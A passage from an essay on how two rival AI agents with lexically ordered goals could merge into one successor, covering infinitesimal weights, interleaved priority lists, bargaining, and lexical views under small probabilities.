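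If both agents use the same ε, no weight produces the order reefs, archives, B's energy, A's energy. B's energy would need to outweigh A's, but its weight, δε, is always smaller than ε. If the agents use different infinitesimals, they can produce this order, for example by giving reefs a weight of 1, archives ε, B's energy ε² and A's energy ε³. They can produce any list that preserves each agent's own order.

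All these mergers satisfy strong Pareto, because an infinitesimal weight is still positive. McCarthy and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which everyone in an infinite population has the same infinitesimal weight. Each person has an ordinary real-valued utility, but society's preferences violate continuity. Infinitesimal weights can therefore make a merged agent violate continuity even if none of its makers do.

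### Large finite weights

A simpler option is to replace 1/ε with a large real number *M*, making A's utility *M* × reefs + energy. Over P, Q and R, any *M* above 9 reproduces A's ranking, because P's extra reef then outweighs Q's nine units of energy. The same *M* works for B, and the sum of the two utilities still selects Q.

As with any heavy weight, the error shows up in lotteries. A prefers a gamble between P and R to Q whenever the chance *p* of P is above zero, but the substitute prefers it only if *p* > 5/(*M* − 4), a threshold of 0.005 when *M* = 1,004.

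The merged agent is also sensitive to its weights when *M* is finite. If both agents use *M* = 1,004 and B's weight falls from 1 to 1 − *w*, the merged agent switches from Q to P when *w* exceeds 4/(*M* − 5), or about 0.4%. As *M* grows, a smaller change in weight is enough to alter the choice.

For some problems, a finite weight gives exactly the lexical answer. In a linear program, the objectives and the limits on the options are all linear, so the options form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and one of the corners is always a best option. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, cite a proof that every such problem has a finite *M* that gives the lexical answer, but add that finding it can take longer than solving the problem one tier at a time. The right *M* also changes with the menu. For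 A's substitute to choose the gamble over Q, as A would, *M* must be above 4 + 5/*p*, so a weight that is large enough for one value of *p* can be too small for a lower one.

In other problems, no finite weight gives the exact answer. Suppose a power plant on *x* units of coast destroys *x*² square kilometres of reef and produces *x* units of energy. A lexical agent builds nothing. An agent that maximises −*Mx*² + *x* builds a plant of size 1/(2*M*), which is small but never zero. With infinitesimal weights, the objective is −*x*² + ε*x*, which is negative for every positive real *x*, so the agent again builds nothing.

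How much this matters depends on how much energy is at stake. Leaving B aside, suppose that A's energy can never exceed *E* units and that the successor maximises *M* × reefs + energy over complete plans. Its plan can have at most *E*/*M* fewer expected reefs than the lexically best plan, because even *E* units of energy could not make up for a larger loss. With *E* = 9 and *M* = 1,004, the loss is less than a hundredth of a reef. A would rather lose all its energy than accept even this. But if the alternative to merging is a war in which A would expect to lose more than a hundredth of a reef, A should prefer the merger by its own standards. A finite weight may therefore be good enough for a peace agreement even if it represents A's priorities poorly.

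A large penalty can also work well for a learning agent in a fixed environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) considers agents whose first priority is to meet a specification and whose second is to collect as much reward as they can. If the penalty is large enough and another parameter is small enough, the best policies maximise the probability of meeting the specification, and they fall short of the lexical optimum only in average reward, by no more than a chosen tolerance.

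The guarantee for A disappears if the energy at stake has no limit. *The Archimedean trap* (Samuel Alexander, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The red button always pays 1. The blue button pays an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000. After press 1,048,576 of the blue button, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, so the agent does better by pressing red. An agent with the true rewards would keep pressing blue. Letting the substitute grow with the number of presses would solve the problem, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the correct actions into the reward, which designers could not do in environments too complex for them to understand. The objection is strongest for a successor meant to last indefinitely, because its makers can't list the choices it will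 face.

Designers can also encode priorities in ordinary numbers without using a large weight. In *Lexicographic Logic*, Charalambidis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020) consider a buyer who cares first whether a car is electric and then whether it is fast. They use a list of truth values to describe how well each car satisfies the buyer, then convert each list into a fraction between −1 and 1. They can do this because they restrict the truth values to a carefully chosen countable set. Like other utilities for countable menus, these fractions rank the cars correctly but may not rank lotteries over them correctly.

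### Computing with infinitesimals

Some programs calculate with infinitesimals, so their users don't have to search for *M*. Cococcioni and colleagues use an infinite unit called "grossone", whose reciprocal serves as ε. They adapt the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of options until it finds the best one. In one of their examples, the first objective is 8*x* + 12*y*, and every point on the segment between (0, 70) and (30, 50) scores the maximum of 840. Of these points, (30, 50) scores best on the second objective. Their program solved a problem with five objectives in 13 steps and one with ten objectives in 29.

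*Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) notes that the tests covered only four examples with at most ten objectives, and that the method took about 32 hours on a problem in later work.

Fiaschi and Cococcioni extended the approach to quadratic objectives, with a method that moves through the interior of the set of options. The usual alternative is to optimise one tier at a time and add each result as a constraint on the next. With quadratic objectives these constraints are curved, so the later steps need a more complicated algorithm. Infinitesimal weights let one algorithm handle all the tiers. On a version of the example above, the program first approached the middle of the segment, reaching about (18.45, 57.70) after five steps. By then the error on the first objective was negligible, so the second objective determined the next step, which led to (29.88,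 50.08).

Computers can store only finitely many coefficients for each number. When Fiaschi and Cococcioni inverted a matrix using three coefficients per number, errors appeared at the scale of ε². With five, the errors shrank to the scale of ε⁴. Their program also stops once the error on each tier is below 10⁻⁸, so its answer can fall short on the top tier by a small real amount. A lexical agent would not accept that loss for any gain on the next tier, so in practice the program's priorities are lexical only down to this tolerance.

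These programs all start from a single list of priorities. *Solving mixed Pareto-Lexicographic multi-objective optimization problems* (Lai, Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2020) studies a problem closer to A and B's, with two or more "priority chains", each a lexically ordered list of objectives. In tests, Lai and colleagues generally found more and better solutions with infinitesimals than with standard methods. However, their method looks for every option that no other option improves on for all the chains, and P, Q and R would all qualify. In a related paper, Lai, Fiaschi and colleagues group objectives of equal importance into "priority levels", much as A's energy and B's archives share a tier when δ = ε, but someone still has to decide which objectives belong together.

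### Where would the infinitesimal ratios come from?

One could object that infinitesimal weights only rename the problem. In the paperclip story, the weights come from each side's chance of winning a war. A 60% chance gives a ratio of 60 to 40, but it doesn't determine whether the second weight should be 40 or 40 − 5ε, or which infinitesimal each agent should use for its lower tier.

Suppose A expects an average of 1.9 reefs after a war, and B expects an average of 0.9 archives. Both then prefer any of P, Q and R to fighting, so the threat of war does not rule out any value of *k*. Energy would affect A's decision to fight only if A expected exactly the same number of reefs from the war and the proposed deal.

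Infinitesimal ratios do have meaning, and an agent's choices can sometimes reveal them. *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1997) gives axioms under which preferences determine unique infinitesimal probabilities. For instance, if an agent considers two events infinitely unlikely but not impossible, and is indifferent between a prize worth 2 in the first and a prize worth 1 in the second, it must consider the second event twice as likely. Such preferences could supply δ if the parties agreed that B had only an infinitesimal chance of winning, but they do not help evenly matched rivals. The successor's own preferences would also reveal its weights, but it has no preferences until its makers choose those weights.

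Philosophers have had a similar dispute about infinite lotteries. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) quotes Alexander Pruss's claim that there is "no rational reason to choose a particular infinitesimal" as an event's probability. It replies that his alternative probabilities are all "external", meaning roughly that they do not come from sequences of ordinary probability assignments. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) proposes to exclude external assignments, which would remove the ambiguity. In a fair lottery with an infinite hyperreal number *H* of tickets, for example, each ticket would have probability 1/*H*. Excluding external assignments would not settle A and B's weights, because every individual hyperreal number, including 1 − 5ε, is internal.

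Symmetry is a better reason to set *k* to zero, but it applies only if the two agents are in equivalent positions. If they were mirror images of each other, any difference between their weights, even an infinitesimal one, would favour one of them for no reason. Because A wants reefs and B wants archives, they would have to agree that a reef counts for exactly as much as an archive, with no infinitesimal difference, and equal military strength does not establish that.

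The objection therefore defeats the idea that strength alone could determine the weights. It has nearly as much force against large finite weights. With *M* = 1,004, changing B's weight by 0.4% is enough to replace Q with P, and rivals are unlikely to know their odds of victory that precisely. Better estimates could in principle settle the finite case, but no real-valued measurement could distinguish 1 from 1 − 5ε.

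The parties would have to bargain over the infinitesimal parts or adopt a convention, such as using the same ε and setting *k* to zero. An agent that expects the convention to hurt it could object that its preferences fit other infinitesimals equally well. But these weights affect the successor's choices only through the order of its tiers and the exchange rates within each tier, so the parties could leave out the infinitesimals and negotiate that order and those rates directly.

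## Putting both agents' priorities in one list

If no two tiers share a level, A and B have only the order of the tiers left to negotiate, and they can write it down as a single list. Interleaving means placing both agents' tiers in that list while keeping each agent's own order. The successor then ranks options lexically by the whole list. *Lexicographic decomposition of preferences* (2013) calls this way of combining rankings a "lexicographic sum". Unlike an ordinary sum, a lexicographic sum depends on which ranking comes first.

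### The six lists

Reefs must come before A's energy, and archives before B's energy. Six lists meet both requirements.

| | List | Successor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reefs, A's energy, archives, B's energy | P, Q, R |
| 2 | Reefs, archives, A's energy, B's energy | P, Q, R |
| 3 | Reefs, archives, B's energy, A's energy | P, R, Q |
| 4 | Archives, B's energy, reefs, A's energy | R, Q, P |
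| 5 | Archives, reefs, B's energy, A's energy | R, Q, P |
| 6 | Archives, reefs, A's energy, B's energy | Q, R, P |

P ranks first under every list that starts with reefs because it is the only option with three. It is ruled out under every list that starts with archives because it keeps one archive, while Q and R keep two. Q and R also have the same number of reefs, so the choice between them depends on whose energy comes first. R ranks first under lists 4 and 5, and Q ranks first under list 6.

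Every list of this kind satisfies strong Pareto. Suppose neither agent ranks X below Y and at least one ranks X above Y. The options must then differ on some tier. Suppose the first such tier in the list belongs to A. All of A's higher tiers come earlier in the list, so X and Y tie on them, and this tier decides A's preference. Since A doesn't rank X below Y, X must be better on this tier, so the successor ranks X above Y. The same argument works if the tier belongs to B, and it extends to any number of agents. It also covers lotteries if the successor compares expected values on each tier.

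The proof depends on keeping each agent's priorities in their original order. A successor that considered A's energy before reefs would choose two reefs and nine units of energy over three reefs and no energy. A prefers the three reefs, so if B were indifferent between the two options, the successor would violate strong Pareto.

Interleaving also avoids the trouble that pooling had with the arbitrary number *k*. In an interleaved list, the successor looks at A's second tier only after the reefs have tied, so adding *k* × reefs to that tier changes nothing. Units don't matter either, because the successor never adds one agent's values to the other's. A and B only have to agree on one of six lists. (With three tiers each they would have 20 to choose from, and with four tiers each, 70.)

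### Conditions that lead to a list

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known theorem about combining rankings. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) gives a compact version for three or more options, in which any rule that meets three conditions is a dictatorship. First, the rule always turns the voters' rankings into a complete, transitive group ranking. Second, it accepts every judgment that all the voters share and no judgment that none of them holds. Third, it decides whether X is at least as good as Y by looking only at which voters think so.

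Under this strict form of independence, a second voter cannot break the first voter's ties. The more usual form allows tie-breaking, because a dictator is then someone whose strict preferences the group always copies, as *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) defines the term. *Arrovian juntas* describes a voting rule in which the decision passes down a hierarchy until it reaches a group that has a strict preference and the power to decide at that level.

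Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens made a positive result out of similar conditions. In *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002), they proved that lexical combination is the only way of combining preferences that meets a set of natural conditions close to Arrow's. *Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007), a note that builds on their analysis, proves a version for two rankings from five conditions:

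- **Permutation Invariance.** Renaming the options changes only the names in the result.
- **Locality.** How the group compares X and Y depends only on how each voter compares X and Y.
- **Abstentions.** If one voter is indifferent, the other decides.
- **Closed Agenda.** The group's verdict is always the verdict of one of the voters.
- **Overruling.** If one voter's opinion prevails over the other's in one disagreement, it prevails in all of them. (Indifference doesn't count as an opinion here.)

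The proof covers every combination of the two voters' views on X and Y. Each voter can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or find the two incomparable, so there are sixteen combinations. Closed Agenda settles the four in which the voters agree, and Abstentions settles six more in which one voter is indifferent. The remaining six form three pairs, and the cases in each pair differ only in which option is called X. When one voter prefers X and the other prefers Y, Closed Agenda requires one of them to win, and Overruling then gives that voter the other disagreements. The merged ranking therefore follows the winner's, except that the other voter's view decides when the winner is indifferent.

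A and B never find options incomparable, so they can disagree in only one way, and the first four conditions are enough to determine a permanent winner. A weighted sum must therefore break at least one of the four, and it always breaks Locality. In the earlier example, raising A's utility for P from 3 to 10 turned a three-way tie into a win for P, although neither agent's ranking changed. The tie also breaks Closed Agenda, because neither agent is indifferent between P and Q. A weighted sum breaks Overruling too, because it favours whichever agent has more at stake in a given comparison.

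Of the six lists, only 1 and 4 meet these conditions when the two voters are A and B themselves. List 6 ranks P and Q as B does, but Q and R as A does. Lists 2, 3 and 5 also follow A in some disagreements and B in others, though showing this for lists 2 and 5 requires options other than P, Q and R. To justify lists 2, 3, 5 and 6, we have to treat each tier as a separate voter, so that reefs, archives and the two energy supplies each have a ranking. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens allow for whole families of rankings, but lexical combination then also permits lists that put A's energy above reefs, so we still need strong Pareto to exclude those.

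The theorem is a good argument for lists only if Locality is a good assumption, and Locality prevents the successor from considering how much each agent gains or loses. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* describes how welfare economists commonly respond by assuming that people's utilities are comparable, which allows utilitarian sums. A and B could do this within a tier by agreeing how many archives are worth one reef. The theorem gives them a reason to use a list only if they can't agree on such a rate or don't want one.

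### Priority operators

Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens also studied cases where some of the rankings have no fixed order of priority. A "priority operator" combines several rankings into one, using a partial order of priority among them. In *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics*, Velázquez-Quesada (2017) states the rule that X is at least as good as Y if every ranking places X at least as high as Y, or if each ranking that doesn't has lower priority than one that places X strictly above Y.

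Two basic operators are enough to build every finite arrangement of priorities. "But" gives the first ranking priority and uses the second to break ties, so A's values are "reefs but A's energy". "On the other hand" gives two rankings equal standing and keeps only the comparisons that hold in both. If the rankings conflict over two options, those options are incomparable.

A and B can combine their tiers in several ways with these operators:

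- (reefs *but* A's energy) *on the other hand* (archives *but* B's energy)
- (reefs *on the other hand* archives) *but* (A's energy *on the other hand* B's energy)

Both arrangements satisfy strong Pareto and leave P, Q and R incomparable. They differ on a fourth option, S = (3,0),(2,0), which keeps three reefs and two archives but supplies no energy. A prefers S to R for the extra reef, while B prefers R for the energy. The first arrangement leaves S and R incomparable. The second ranks S above R because S is better on reefs and no worse on archives. It puts reefs and archives ahead of either agent's energy but doesn't rank them against each other.

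However, a successor still has to act when its options are incomparable. If it picks at random or follows some default, the parties will want to negotiate over that too. The six interleaved lists never leave options incomparable because they use only "but".

### The advantage of first place

The serious objection to a list is that the agent whose priority comes first decides everything except exact ties. Suppose each option has 0 to 9 reefs and 0 to 9 archives, with every combination equally likely, and we compare two options at random. Under list 2, reefs determine the result in 90% of comparisons, archives in 9%, and energy in the remaining 1%. If the top tier is an area of reef or an expected number of reefs, ties may almost never occur.

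In an example by Velázquez-Quesada, three friends rank three films. The friend with the highest priority likes two equally and the third least. The second friend breaks the tie, and the last friend's ranking "is never consulted". The priorities in this model reflect how reliable an agent considers each of the others, and reliability could be a good reason to defer to someone. A and B are rivals with different goals, and neither has such a reason to defer to the other.

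A list is even less suitable for agents with ordinary utilities. Two such agents have one tier each, so the agent listed first gets its way whenever it isn't indifferent, even if a small sacrifice would bring the other a huge gain. Adding C, who wants only the telescope that P provides, to the merger of A and B makes 30 lists possible. The telescope decides the choice only in the six lists that start with it, and three of those would have led to P anyway, so adding C changes the result in just three. In the other 24, the choice has already been settled for P by reefs or against P by archives. A list can't give C the moderate influence that a weight could.

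### Drawing lots for first place

A and B could draw lots to decide whose priority comes first before they build the successor. If reefs come first with probability *p*, A can expect 2 + *p* reefs and B can expect 2 − *p* archives. Suppose again that a war would leave A with 1.9 expected reefs and B with 0.9 expected archives. Both then prefer the draw to war at any *p*, and they can set *p* to match their chances of winning without comparing reefs with archives. Real-valued measures of strength don't determine infinitesimal weights, but they can determine the odds of the draw. For example, a 60% chance of winning the war can become a 60% chance of first place.

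But the draw can be worse for both agents than an option that every list rejects. Suppose a compromise offers 2.9 reefs and 1.9 archives. Both agents prefer it to an even draw, which gives 2.5 expected reefs and 1.5 expected archives. No interleaved list would choose the compromise, because P has more reefs and both Q and R have more archives. This can happen even though each list satisfies strong Pareto on its own.

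The loser must also be unable to back out. In this example, B would accept P even after losing the draw, because one archive is better than the 0.9 it expects from war. But if the winner's successor would leave the loser with nothing, the loser would rather fight, so both agents would have to give up control of their assets before the draw.

### Pooling only the top tiers

A merged list can also add reefs and archives together with real weights, as in a pooled merger, and then list the two energy supplies separately. This rule satisfies strong Pareto too. If neither agent ranks X below Y, X has at least as many reefs and at least as many archives as Y. The sums can therefore tie only if X and Y have the same number of each, and the energy tiers then decide as in any interleaved list. The rule also avoids the compromise problem, because with equal weights an outcome with 2.9 reefs and 1.9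 archives scores 4.8, while P, Q and R each score 4.

When only P, Q and R are available, all three tie on the sum. If A's energy comes next, the successor chooses Q. If B's energy comes next, it chooses P, which gives B five units of energy but is the option B likes least. Giving B's energy priority harms B because the successor compares P and R on energy, whereas B compares archives first and prefers R, which has more of them. The result again depends on the arbitrary *k*. If B reports its second tier as energy + *k* × archives, P scores 5 + *k* and R scores 4 + 2*k*, so R wins when *k* is above 1.

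A and B can remove this dependence by adding a tier for reefs alone directly after the sum. Two options that tie on both the sum and reefs must also tie on archives, so the successor compares energy only where each agent would. With this tier it chooses P. With a tier for archives instead, it chooses Q or R, depending on whose energy tier comes next. The agents still have to decide who comes first, but that decision now matters only when options tie on the weighted sum.

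### Bargaining over the top tiers first

A and B could bargain over reefs and archives first and then over energy, instead of fixing weights or an order. A widely used bargaining rule by the mathematician John Nash selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. The rule applies directly to each top tier because each is a real-valued quantity.

A lottery that yields P with probability *p*, and otherwise Q or R, gives 2 + *p* expected reefs and 2 − *p* expected archives. The gains over war are 0.1 + *p* for A and 1.1 − *p* for B. Their product is greatest at *p* = ½, so the top-tier bargain fixes a 50% chance of P. It doesn't determine how to divide the other 50% between Q and R, because they have the same numbers of reefs and archives.

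If Q gets a probability of *q*, A expects 2 + 5*q* units of energy and B expects 4.5 − 4*q*, where *q* is at most ½. The second bargain needs a new fallback, because the bargain over the top tier already used the threat of war. Suppose the fallback is the least energy each agent could receive from these lotteries, which is 2 for A and 2.5 for B. Nash's rule then gives *q* = ¼. The final agreement is a 50% chance of P and a 25% chance each of Q and R, with 3.25 expected units of energy for A and 3.5 for B.

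The agents have something left to bargain over here only because Q and R happen to tie on both top tiers. If R also preserved a few extra documents, worth a hundredth of an archive, the top-tier bargain would exclude Q, because replacing it with R would give B more archives without reducing A's reefs. The rule would then select about a 50% chance of P and a 50% chance of R. Only that lottery gives exactly those expected numbers of reefs and archives, so there would be no second bargain in which A could object to its expected energy falling from 3.25 to about 2.

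The same thing happens whenever the top-tier bargain has a unique outcome. The options that remain must match it exactly on both reefs and archives, and often only one plan does. Energy is especially unlikely to survive as a separate issue if it has other uses. If one more unit could make a reef or an archive even slightly safer, an efficient bargain over the top tiers would already have spent it. The agents could agree to treat small differences as ties, but A and B, as described so far, care about every difference on their top tiers. (Agents whose priorities have thresholds might not.)

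Bargaining also gives the parties a reason to make threats. If B could credibly threaten to lower A's expected number of reefs in a war from 1.9 to 1.5, Nash's rule would reduce the chance of P from 50% to 30%. B could also demand all of A's energy in return for not putting a single reef at risk, and A would agree. Once the parties have settled on a list, there is less room for this kind of pressure, although threats could affect which list they choose.

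### Compatible and competing priorities

How much an agent gains from being first in the list depends on whether the two agents' top priorities conflict. Suppose the successor has a fixed stock of matter. A reef needs 10 units, an archive needs 20, and each leftover unit can supply one unit of energy. Suppose also that the list puts both top tiers before both energy tiers, as lists 2, 3, 5 and 6 do.

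| Matter and goals | Reefs first | Archives first | Left for energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units; A wants up to 3 reefs, B up to 2 archives | 3 reefs, 2 archives | 3 reefs, 2 archives | 30 |
| 50 units; the same goals | 3 reefs, 1 archive | 1 reef, 2 archives | 0 |
| 100 units; each wants as many as possible | 10 reefs, 0 archives | 0 reefs, 5 archives | 0 |

In the first row, both top priorities can be fully satisfied, so the order of reefs and archives makes no difference and the agents don't need an exchange rate between them. That leaves 30 units, so the lower tiers matter a great deal. But if each agent wants as much energy as possible, whichever agent's energy supply is listed third gets all 30, and the order of the list again gives one agent an advantage. A and B could avoid this by dividing the energy or drawing lots for it.

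Putting the two top tiers first also matters. Under list 1, A would take 30 units for its reefs and the other 70 for energy, and B would get no archives, even though there was enough matter for both agents' top priorities.

Top priorities can be compatible without an upper limit if they use different resources. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Will MacAskill imagines environmentalists who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth while the utilitarians settled distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they wanted. But if the utilitarians were lexical agents whose top priority was the total amount of joy, with no limit, they would also want the Earth's matter, however little joy it added, and they would get it if the merged list put their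 priority first. An agreement to leave the Earth alone would then need a weight, a bargain or a limit on the utilitarians' goal.

A goal with a finite target leaves resources for lower tiers only if the successor can reach the target and then stop spending on it. In the second row, the targets are finite but together require 70 units, and only 50 are available. The first agent reaches its target, the second falls short, and nobody gets any energy. Even with 100 units, A's three reefs might each face some small risk that extra guards could reduce. If more guards always made the reefs a little safer, A's top tier would never be fully satisfied, and the first row would have the same outcome as the third.

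In the third row, both agents want as much of the same resource as possible. The goal in first place takes all of it, so lower tiers never come into play. Pooling doesn't help the weaker party, because the weighted sum puts all the matter into one goal, as it did with paperclips and thumbtacks. The successor builds only reefs if an archive counts for less than two reefs, and only archives if it counts for more. A bargain can still divide the matter. If both agents get nothing without an agreement, Nash's rule gives each of them half, for an average of 5 reefs and 2.5 archives. An even draw for first place has the same expected result, so drawing lots wastes nothing in this case.

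MacAskill thinks trade is much less likely to benefit both sides when each values resources in direct proportion to their quantity. He also suggests that many groups may come to value resources this way after advanced AI has made them rich enough to satisfy their more limited wants. A and B could still gain by avoiding a war, or by trading if they valued different resources, such as nearby and distant ones. Otherwise, the merger can only divide the matter between them.

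## The problem of small probabilities

Lower tiers can go unused even when matter is plentiful, because almost everything an agent does slightly changes the chance of something else. A power plant might leak into the sea, or a supply ship might run aground on a reef. An agent that compares its options first by expected reefs will decide by these differences, however small, and will hardly ever reach its second tier.

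### Why ties are rare

Suppose A has three reefs and must choose between two sites for a power plant. The northern site would supply 900 units of energy, with a one-in-50-million chance of destroying a reef. The southern site would supply 100 units, with a one-in-100-million chance. The expected vectors are (2.99999998, 900) and (2.99999999, 100), so A builds in the south. It gives up 800 units of energy to reduce the chance of losing a reef by one in 100 million, and it would still build in the south if the northern site supplied a million times as much energy.

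Energy would matter only if the two risks were exactly equal. Suppose the difference in expected reefs between two plans can be anything from −0.001 to 0.001, and A calculates it to twelve decimal places. If the roughly two billion possible values are equally likely, an agent that makes a thousand choices a day will find a tie about once every 5,500 years.

One could conclude that A would do best to delete its second tier, because comparing options on energy takes some effort that A could put into guarding reefs. A would prefer deletion even if it raised the expected number of reefs by only a trillionth, whatever the loss in energy.

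The usual reply is that ties do occur when the agent can't affect the top tier. If every reef is either dead or as safe as A can make it, all of A's options tie on reefs and A chooses by energy alone. This shows that a second tier can matter, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about effort. A would still delete the tier if the saved effort had any chance of helping a reef before such a tie occurred. A better answer is that A can ignore its second tier until it finds a tie, so keeping the tier takes almost no effort.

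Ties also occur when the top tier is coarse. For this, A would have to ignore small differences in the expected number of reefs, for example by rounding to the nearest thousandth. Counting only whole reefs is not enough, because their expected number can still take any value. With rounding, the two sites would tie, and A would build in the north. But rounding breaks strong independence. A would prefer (2.001, 0) to (2, 9), because the first still has more reefs after rounding. If each had only a one-in-four chance, with (2, 0) otherwise, the mixtures would be (2.00025, 0) and (2, 2.25). These tie on reefs after rounding, so A would prefer the second.

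An agent's model of the world can be coarse too. If A's model contains no link between reefs and the colour of its office walls, all colours tie exactly, and A can choose the paint that saves the most energy. A more detailed model might include a link, so an agent that understands the world better will probably have fewer ties.

### Huemer's trilemma

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that small probabilities are a problem for every lexical view, including those that don't compare expected values. The argument runs as follows:

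1. A lexical view holds that some reason outweighs any amount of some lesser good, at least when an agent is certain that the reason applies.
2. Suppose one act would produce a large amount of the lesser good but has a probability *p* of violating the higher priority. The alternative would do neither. With everything else about the case fixed, the priority can prevail whenever *p* is above 0, only when *p* is 1, or whenever *p* is above some threshold in between.
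3. Each of these rules has unacceptable consequences.
4. We should therefore give the higher reason a large but finite weight *W*, so that a probability *p* of violating it has weight *p* × *W*.

If the priority prevails at any probability, it determines almost everything the agent does. Huemer's example is a donor who believes, as Derek Parfit suggested, that the best things in life outweigh any quantity of lesser benefits. The donor can support an art school or help people whose lives are barely worth living. Training almost anyone as an artist has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so on this view all charitable money should go to art. Perhaps all government money should too, except what is needed for police, roads and other services that art depends on.

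This is A's situation when it chooses between the two sites. A does avoid a worse problem that affects absolute prohibitions. If any chance of breaking a forgotten promise made an act wrong, every act would be wrong. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) distinguishes views that forbid a kind of act whatever the alternatives from views that rank the available acts. A ranks the available acts, so it can always pick the one with the least risk.

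If the priority applies only when the outcome is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. A would then accept a 99.9% chance of losing a reef in exchange for enough energy.

A threshold avoids both extremes, but it can permit two acts separately and forbid them together. The best-known example comes from Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different routes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe you should kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill someone who threatens them by accident. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permitted on its own, but if you shoot both skiers, the chance of killing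 at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, which is over the threshold.

The same thing happens with reasons for acting. In another of Huemer's examples, a donor has $20,000 and two struggling artists each need $10,000. If each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, each gift considered separately should go to the poor instead. But the combined chance is above the threshold, so the donor should support both artists.

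One could respond by applying the threshold to all of an agent's actions together. Huemer objects that a jury might then need to be 99% sure of guilt if it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence, while another jury needed to be only 95% sure. Applying the threshold to each potential victim instead has even stranger results. With a limit of 10% per person, a soldier would be forbidden to shoot one man with a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, but allowed to fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, because each resident would have only a 10% chance of dying.

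Huemer's argument is strong against thresholds but weaker against A, because A compares the expected number of reefs, which treats two small risks consistently whether A considers them separately or together. This comparison is very demanding, but that, like the charge of fanaticism, is an objection to A's values, and a rival that wants to merge with A has to deal with the values A has.

### Ignoring small risks

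Several philosophers have tried to keep lexical priorities while letting an agent ignore some risks. Lee-Stronach's rule first removes sufficiently unlikely possibilities, then compares expected vectors lexically. In the main example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. The official puts pedestrians' safety on the top tier and passengers' satisfaction on the second.

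| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Value if careless | Value if careful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | (−1000, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Keep the limit | 45% | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.9, −1) |

An ordinary lexical comparison favours the current limit, because −0.9 is better than −1. Lee-Stronach's rule ignores any possibility whose odds relative to a more likely one are too low, for example below 1 to 99. With the 0.1% chance ignored, the option of raising the limit scores (0, 1), so the official raises it.

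The rule now lets passengers' satisfaction count, but it also makes the official choose the option with the greater expected harm to pedestrians. This changes the decision on the top tier itself, which is a serious drawback for an agent like A.

Lee-Stronach chooses the threshold that would produce the best expected results if the official always followed it. An official with limited time and imperfect evidence does better by not investigating every far-fetched danger. But Lee-Stronach concedes that more capable agents may be able to handle extremely small probabilities, which would bring the problem back. A successor built by two advanced AIs would presumably be such an agent.

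Lee-Stronach also argues that cases like the two skiers depend on describing one decision in two ways. The official could treat carelessness on weekdays and carelessness at weekends as separate possibilities, each too unlikely to consider, or as a single possibility that is likely enough to consider. The choice depends on whether the official cares about risks to particular groups or about the total risk, and once the official has chosen, there is only one verdict.

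Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows that ignoring small probabilities makes the verdict depend on how outcomes are described. Suppose ten of ten million identical pills are poisonous, the rest cure headaches, and you ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. If "handing over a poisonous pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million and you must consider it. If each poisonous pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million and you can ignore them all. If every harmless pill is also a separate outcome, you ignore everything that could happen and have nothing left to calculate. Lee-Stronach's use of odds prevents this last result, because the most likely outcome always remains, but dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

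Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car killed someone on a short trip to buy painkillers, there would have to be some explanation, such as a sudden loss of consciousness, so you may ignore the risk and fetch the painkillers. If you pick a pill at random and it is poisonous, no such explanation is needed, so you may not hand over a random pill even if only one in a billion is poisonous.

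Dividing an outcome into parts doesn't avoid this rule. The abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of the abnormalities of X and Y, so at least one part of a divided outcome is as normal as the whole. Smith proves that once the outcomes are fine-grained enough, dividing them further makes no difference.

The main drawback is that abnormal outcomes can be probable, so the rule could let an agent ignore a likely outcome. Smith admits this and finds it troubling, although a stricter threshold would help in practice. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raised another objection. If two acts have the same results in every normal situation but the second is worse in an abnormal one, an agent that ignores abnormal situations may choose the second act, although it is never better. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that the agent could break such ties by ordinary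 expected utility. Smith also accepts that an agent may ignore some extremely severe possibilities, such as a shopping trip causing a nuclear war through a collision with a diplomat's car.

This approach would give A only part of what it needs. A could ignore bizarre chains of events that end in the loss of a reef. But if both power plants occasionally leak for ordinary reasons, a leak is not abnormal, so the difference in risk would still decide where A builds.

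### Permitting more than one choice

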